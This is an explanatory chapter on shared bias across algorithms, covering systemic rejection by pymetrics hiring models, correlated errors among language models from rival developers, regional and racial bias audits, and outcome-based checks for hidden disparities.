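A duty to search is easier to justify than a duty to adopt what the search finds. Searching takes staff time and computing power, and it shows how much accuracy, if any, the lender would lose by narrowing the gap. If it would lose none, as with alternative A in the invented table, the lender has no good reason to keep its current model. If it would lose some, someone has to decide how much loss is reasonable, and comparing more models will not settle that.

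## Hiring algorithms and language models that share a bias

Comparing a lender's models can show that a disparity was avoidable, but not if every model has the same bias. Hiring algorithms from a single vendor can share a bias, and so can language models from rival developers.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and altruism. The vendor's models did not use names, résumés or photographs.

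For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, about 58% of applicants on average. Each position received roughly 2,400 applications, too many for employers to review by hand, so the researchers treat "not recommended" as a rejection.

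These models share a vendor, a method and most of their games, so the same bias could appear in many of them. They are not strictly competing models, because they predict fit for different jobs.

### How pooling hides a disparity

US hiring guidelines use the same kind of ratio as the Upstart monitor, but compare each group's selection rate, $s_g$, with that of the most selected group, $s_{\text{top}}$. A position has adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. To check for chance, the researchers calculated

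$$z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_g}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac1{n_g}+\frac1{n_{\text{top}}}\right)}},$$

where $n_g$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and $\hat p$ is the share of both groups together that the model recommends. The difference counts as significant if $z$ is at least 1.96.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain why it matters which applications go into the calculation. With invented numbers, the example looks like this:

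| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

The finance position fails the test, with a $z$ of 2.9, even though the pooled figures show perfect equality. The warehouse model's leniency does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

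In the real data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had published a similarly reassuring pooled result. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

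These counts include a correction because some positions will fail by chance when a researcher tests hundreds of them. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have been counted as having adverse impact against Black applicants.

Testing positions separately can also miss disparities. If the finance position had only 20 applicants from each group, the same selection rates would give a $z$ of 1.3, and the position would pass. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, which made many positions too small to test.

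Co-author Dan Jurafsky says in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) that the cause of the disparities is unknown. Another co-author, Sarah Bana, guesses in an interview in Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026) that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone who has lived in poverty may play it more cautiously. Bana also says that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. If several employers have similar workforces, their models could all learn the same shortcut.

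### Rejected everywhere

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people keep getting the same result from different decision-makers. Its most harmful form is the one Creel and Hellman worried about, in which every employer turns the same person away. Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, call this systemic rejection.

Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers calculated how often this would happen if the decisions were independent. For an applicant to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1,\dots,s_k$, the probability is

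$$P(\text{rejected by all})=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k).$$

Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%. If the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being rejected from all three is $0.4\times0.5\times0.3=6\%$. If all three decisions use the same score with different cutoffs, anyone who fails the most lenient cutoff also fails the others, so the chance is 30%.

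On average, pymetrics did not recommend 41.8% of applications. At that rate, independent decisions would reject 3.1% of people who apply to four positions, and 0.02% of people who apply to ten, from every position. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. The researchers' own calculation used the selection rate of each position a person had applied to, because someone who applies only to very selective positions will often be rejected everywhere even if the decisions are independent. Systemic rejection was still more common than this calculation predicted, whatever the number of applications.

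The 10% figure is more reliable than the 4% figure. It represents about 3,600 of the 35,712 people who made exactly four applications, whereas the 4% represents about 20 of the 522 people who made ten.

The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but few applicants encountered the same one twice. More often, employers relied on the same game results. The vendor stored each person's results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant at every employer.

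The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of systemic rejection was close to what would be expected if firms made their decisions independently. For two applications, for example, the expected rate was 57.7% and the actual rate was 58.2%.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Their fictitious applicants therefore had few strengths or weaknesses that every employer would notice. Real applicants differ more, and competent employers would turn down many of the same people without sharing an algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. Their results show that the models' decisions were linked, but not how many of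 the repeated rejections were mistakes.

A simulation suggests that most people rejected everywhere they applied were suitable for some job. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, which produced results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. But people apply for only some jobs, and if they chose at random among positions that attract similar applicants, they would need 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

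### Would different models help?

An employer that chooses a different model from its competitors may still reject many of the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms decided independently, $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those résumés were probably a poor match for the job, but the gap is too large to treat the models' ratings as independent.

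It is less clear whether a shared algorithm is bad for applicants as a whole. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so the same number of people found work however the firms ranked them. When all the firms used the same model, the successful applicants received more offers and could choose a job they liked better. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also caution against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with crop monoculture. These arguments are little comfort to people whom the shared model ranks low, especially if it does so because of their race.

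### Thirty-four regions and six language models

Language models from rival developers can also share stereotypes. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three Chinese and three American models on China's 34 provincial-level regions. Each question described two people who differed only in their home region and required the model to choose one. The nine tasks were split equally between education, work and social life. In one, the model had to pick the student with more research potential, and in another, a partner for a project.

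The researchers compared every pair of regions in both orders, so each region appeared in 66 comparisons per task. A region's score is the share of those comparisons that it won. If a model chose at random, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. If it ranked all 34 regions and always chose the higher-ranked one, the standard deviation would be 0.30, the maximum. The models' standard deviations ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, so most came close to following a fixed ranking.

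The models also ranked the regions similarly, as measured by rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the regions in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

| Type of decision | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Work | 0.85 |
| Social life | 0.74 |
| Education | 0.60 |

An auditor who compared these models on work decisions would find little disagreement, even though every model treated otherwise identical people differently because of where they came from.

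Two features of the test make the bias look stronger than it might be in practice. The models had to choose, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. A slight preference would matter less often in real hiring, where candidates also differ in other ways. The work tasks asked who was more likely to have a certain occupation, such as cleaner, nurse or lawyer, rather than whom to hire, so some agreement could reflect real differences between regional workforces.

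The work scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with a region's total economic output and 0.71 with its number of broadband subscriptions, but only 0.51 with income per person. Regions with more people tend to have higher output and more subscriptions. The models may therefore partly favour places that appear often in online text, a shortcut that any developer's model could learn.

### Whether the dissenting model is fairer

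The lower average for education is mostly due to one model, GLM-5.2, whose correlations with the other five ranged from −0.02 to 0.40. The other five agreed with each other about as closely on education as on work.

However, GLM-5.2 was not much fairer. Its scores on the three education tasks had standard deviations of 0.24, 0.24 and 0.27, only a little below the maximum of 0.30. It still strongly favoured some students over identical ones, but its preferences differed from the other models'. The others tended to favour students from higher-income regions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.84, while GLM-5.2's correlation with income was 0.02. GLM-5.2 largely agreed with the other models on work decisions, and its ratings of traits such as intelligence and friendliness varied more between regions than any other model's.

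The disagreement was still useful because it showed that the usual ranking of students was not inevitable. But an employer or university that switched to GLM-5.2 would mainly change which regions were at a disadvantage.

An audit of hiring decisions found dissenters of other kinds. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in its favour for white names was therefore

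$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024}=2.1\text{ percentage points}.$$

Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given the number of tests. The other four had no clear gap. Anyone who took the majority as the standard would notice the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo but miss the opposite bias in the later models.

Gao and colleagues also compared men and women. Ten of the 12 later models they tested favoured women. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, had no clear gap, so in this case the minority was fairer. Being in the minority is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is fair, and an auditor has to measure each model's gap against zero.

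Other studies have also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models on 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women. But the direction varies between studies, and *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) notes that conflicting results may come from differences in what the studies measured rather than from the models.

### Six models that differ only in degree

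Sometimes the models don't disagree. Zhou (2026), in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, gave six models 73 stereotypes about gender, region or occupation. The models estimated how many people in society hold each view, from 1 (almost nobody) to 5 (almost everyone), then did the same for a version about a different group. An invented pair is "Women are bad at maths" and "Men are bad at maths".

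All six models rated the stereotype as more common than the reversed version. The average difference was 0.84 points for MiMo-V2.5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 2.08 for Qwen3.7-Max.

The largest disagreement between any two models was 1.24 points, less than the average lean of 1.35 points across all six. An auditor who used MiMo-V2.5 as a neutral reference would find a lean of 1.24 points in Qwen3.7-Max and none in MiMo-V2.5 itself. Subtracting the models' average, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their analysis of sentence scores, would remove the shared lean.

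Zhou's test does not show that the models endorse these stereotypes, because a positive difference is correct if more people believe that women are bad at maths than believe that men are. A survey of the public could show how much of each model's difference is accurate.

Asking the models directly whether a stereotype is plausible would have been less informative. In a pilot study, 80% of the ratings were 1 or 2. Zhou attributes the low ratings to safety training, which makes models cautious about offensive statements. All the models could agree on a low score and appear unbiased, even if they used the stereotype elsewhere.

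### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared errors are easier to measure on factual questions, because the right answers are known. Kim and colleagues used existing test results for more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for questions about Colombian law. The majority answer among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of those questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%.

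Adding more models helps little when their errors are correlated. If $n$ models have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.591. Thirty models would therefore be worth only $30/(1+29\times0.591)\approx1.65$ independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.7.

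Shared training data is a likely cause. Developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so their training data contains many of the same stereotypes and misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that shared training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback explain the high correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. However, correlated forecasting errors are weak evidence of shared bias. If three good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same large error, though none of them made a mistake.

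Training on human feedback can also create a new shared bias. Gao and colleagues think this later stage of training may explain why hiring models went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones. If so, several developers may have overcorrected for the same bias.

Shared components are another cause of similar errors. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, pairs of models built on the same architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs from the same company did so about 7 points more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of that similarity may come from faulty answer keys, since models that give the correct answer will all be marked wrong for it.

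A model can also inherit mistakes by training on another model's answers. Direct evidence of this is scarce because developers rarely publish their training data, but Kim and colleagues found one suggestive case. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. For two closely related models from Meta, the figure was 97%. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models. A shared component or training one model on the other's output could explain the match, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

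### Models with different origins

A natural remedy is to compare models from different families, meaning models that come from different developers or designs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps, using 15 models that judged whether claims were true. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

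$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that the researchers found by one method for models in the same family, both would accept 9.8%. With 0.26, the average for models from different families, both would accept 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 10% would help much more than choosing models from different families, because both would then accept 4.2% even at the higher correlation.

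The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller than in this example. Under one method of reading the models' judgments, pairs from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Under another method, the rate was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. An auditor should therefore choose models whose errors are known to differ, instead of assuming that using different families is enough.

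Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check detects only contradictions, so it would miss a stereotype that a model applies consistently, such as always preferring applicants from Shanghai to applicants from Gansu.

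### Changing the group and checking outcomes

Di and colleagues found regional preferences, and Gao and colleagues found opposite racial leans in their audit. Both used tests that change only the group, like those used on hate speech filters. These tests work even when every model has the same bias.

But such a test would not have worked on the pymetrics models, because their inputs were game results, with no name or other label to swap. Bommasani and colleagues could find the disparities only because some applicants had stated their race and the vendor shared its records. Even then, a disparity in recommendations does not establish that the models misjudged anyone.

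An employer needs evidence from outside the models to find out whether they share a bias. Such evidence is most clearly useful where the facts are easy to check. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compared four language models' answers about the world's writing systems with a reference database. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items.

The equivalent in hiring is to see how rejected applicants would have done in the job. Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the screening stage and follow their progress. Suppose an employer hires 100 Black and 100 white applicants at random from those the model rejected, and 50 of the Black employees and 30 of the white employees do well. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Capable people made up a larger share of the rejected Black applicants than of the rejected white applicants, even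 if every other model would have rejected them too.

The employer would still need a fair measure of performance. The health programme lacked a fair measure of need because it used cost instead. If managers underrate Black employees, their ratings could hide the mistakes that the trial was meant to find. Objective measures such as sales or completed work may be less vulnerable to this bias, provided managers assign customers and tasks fairly.
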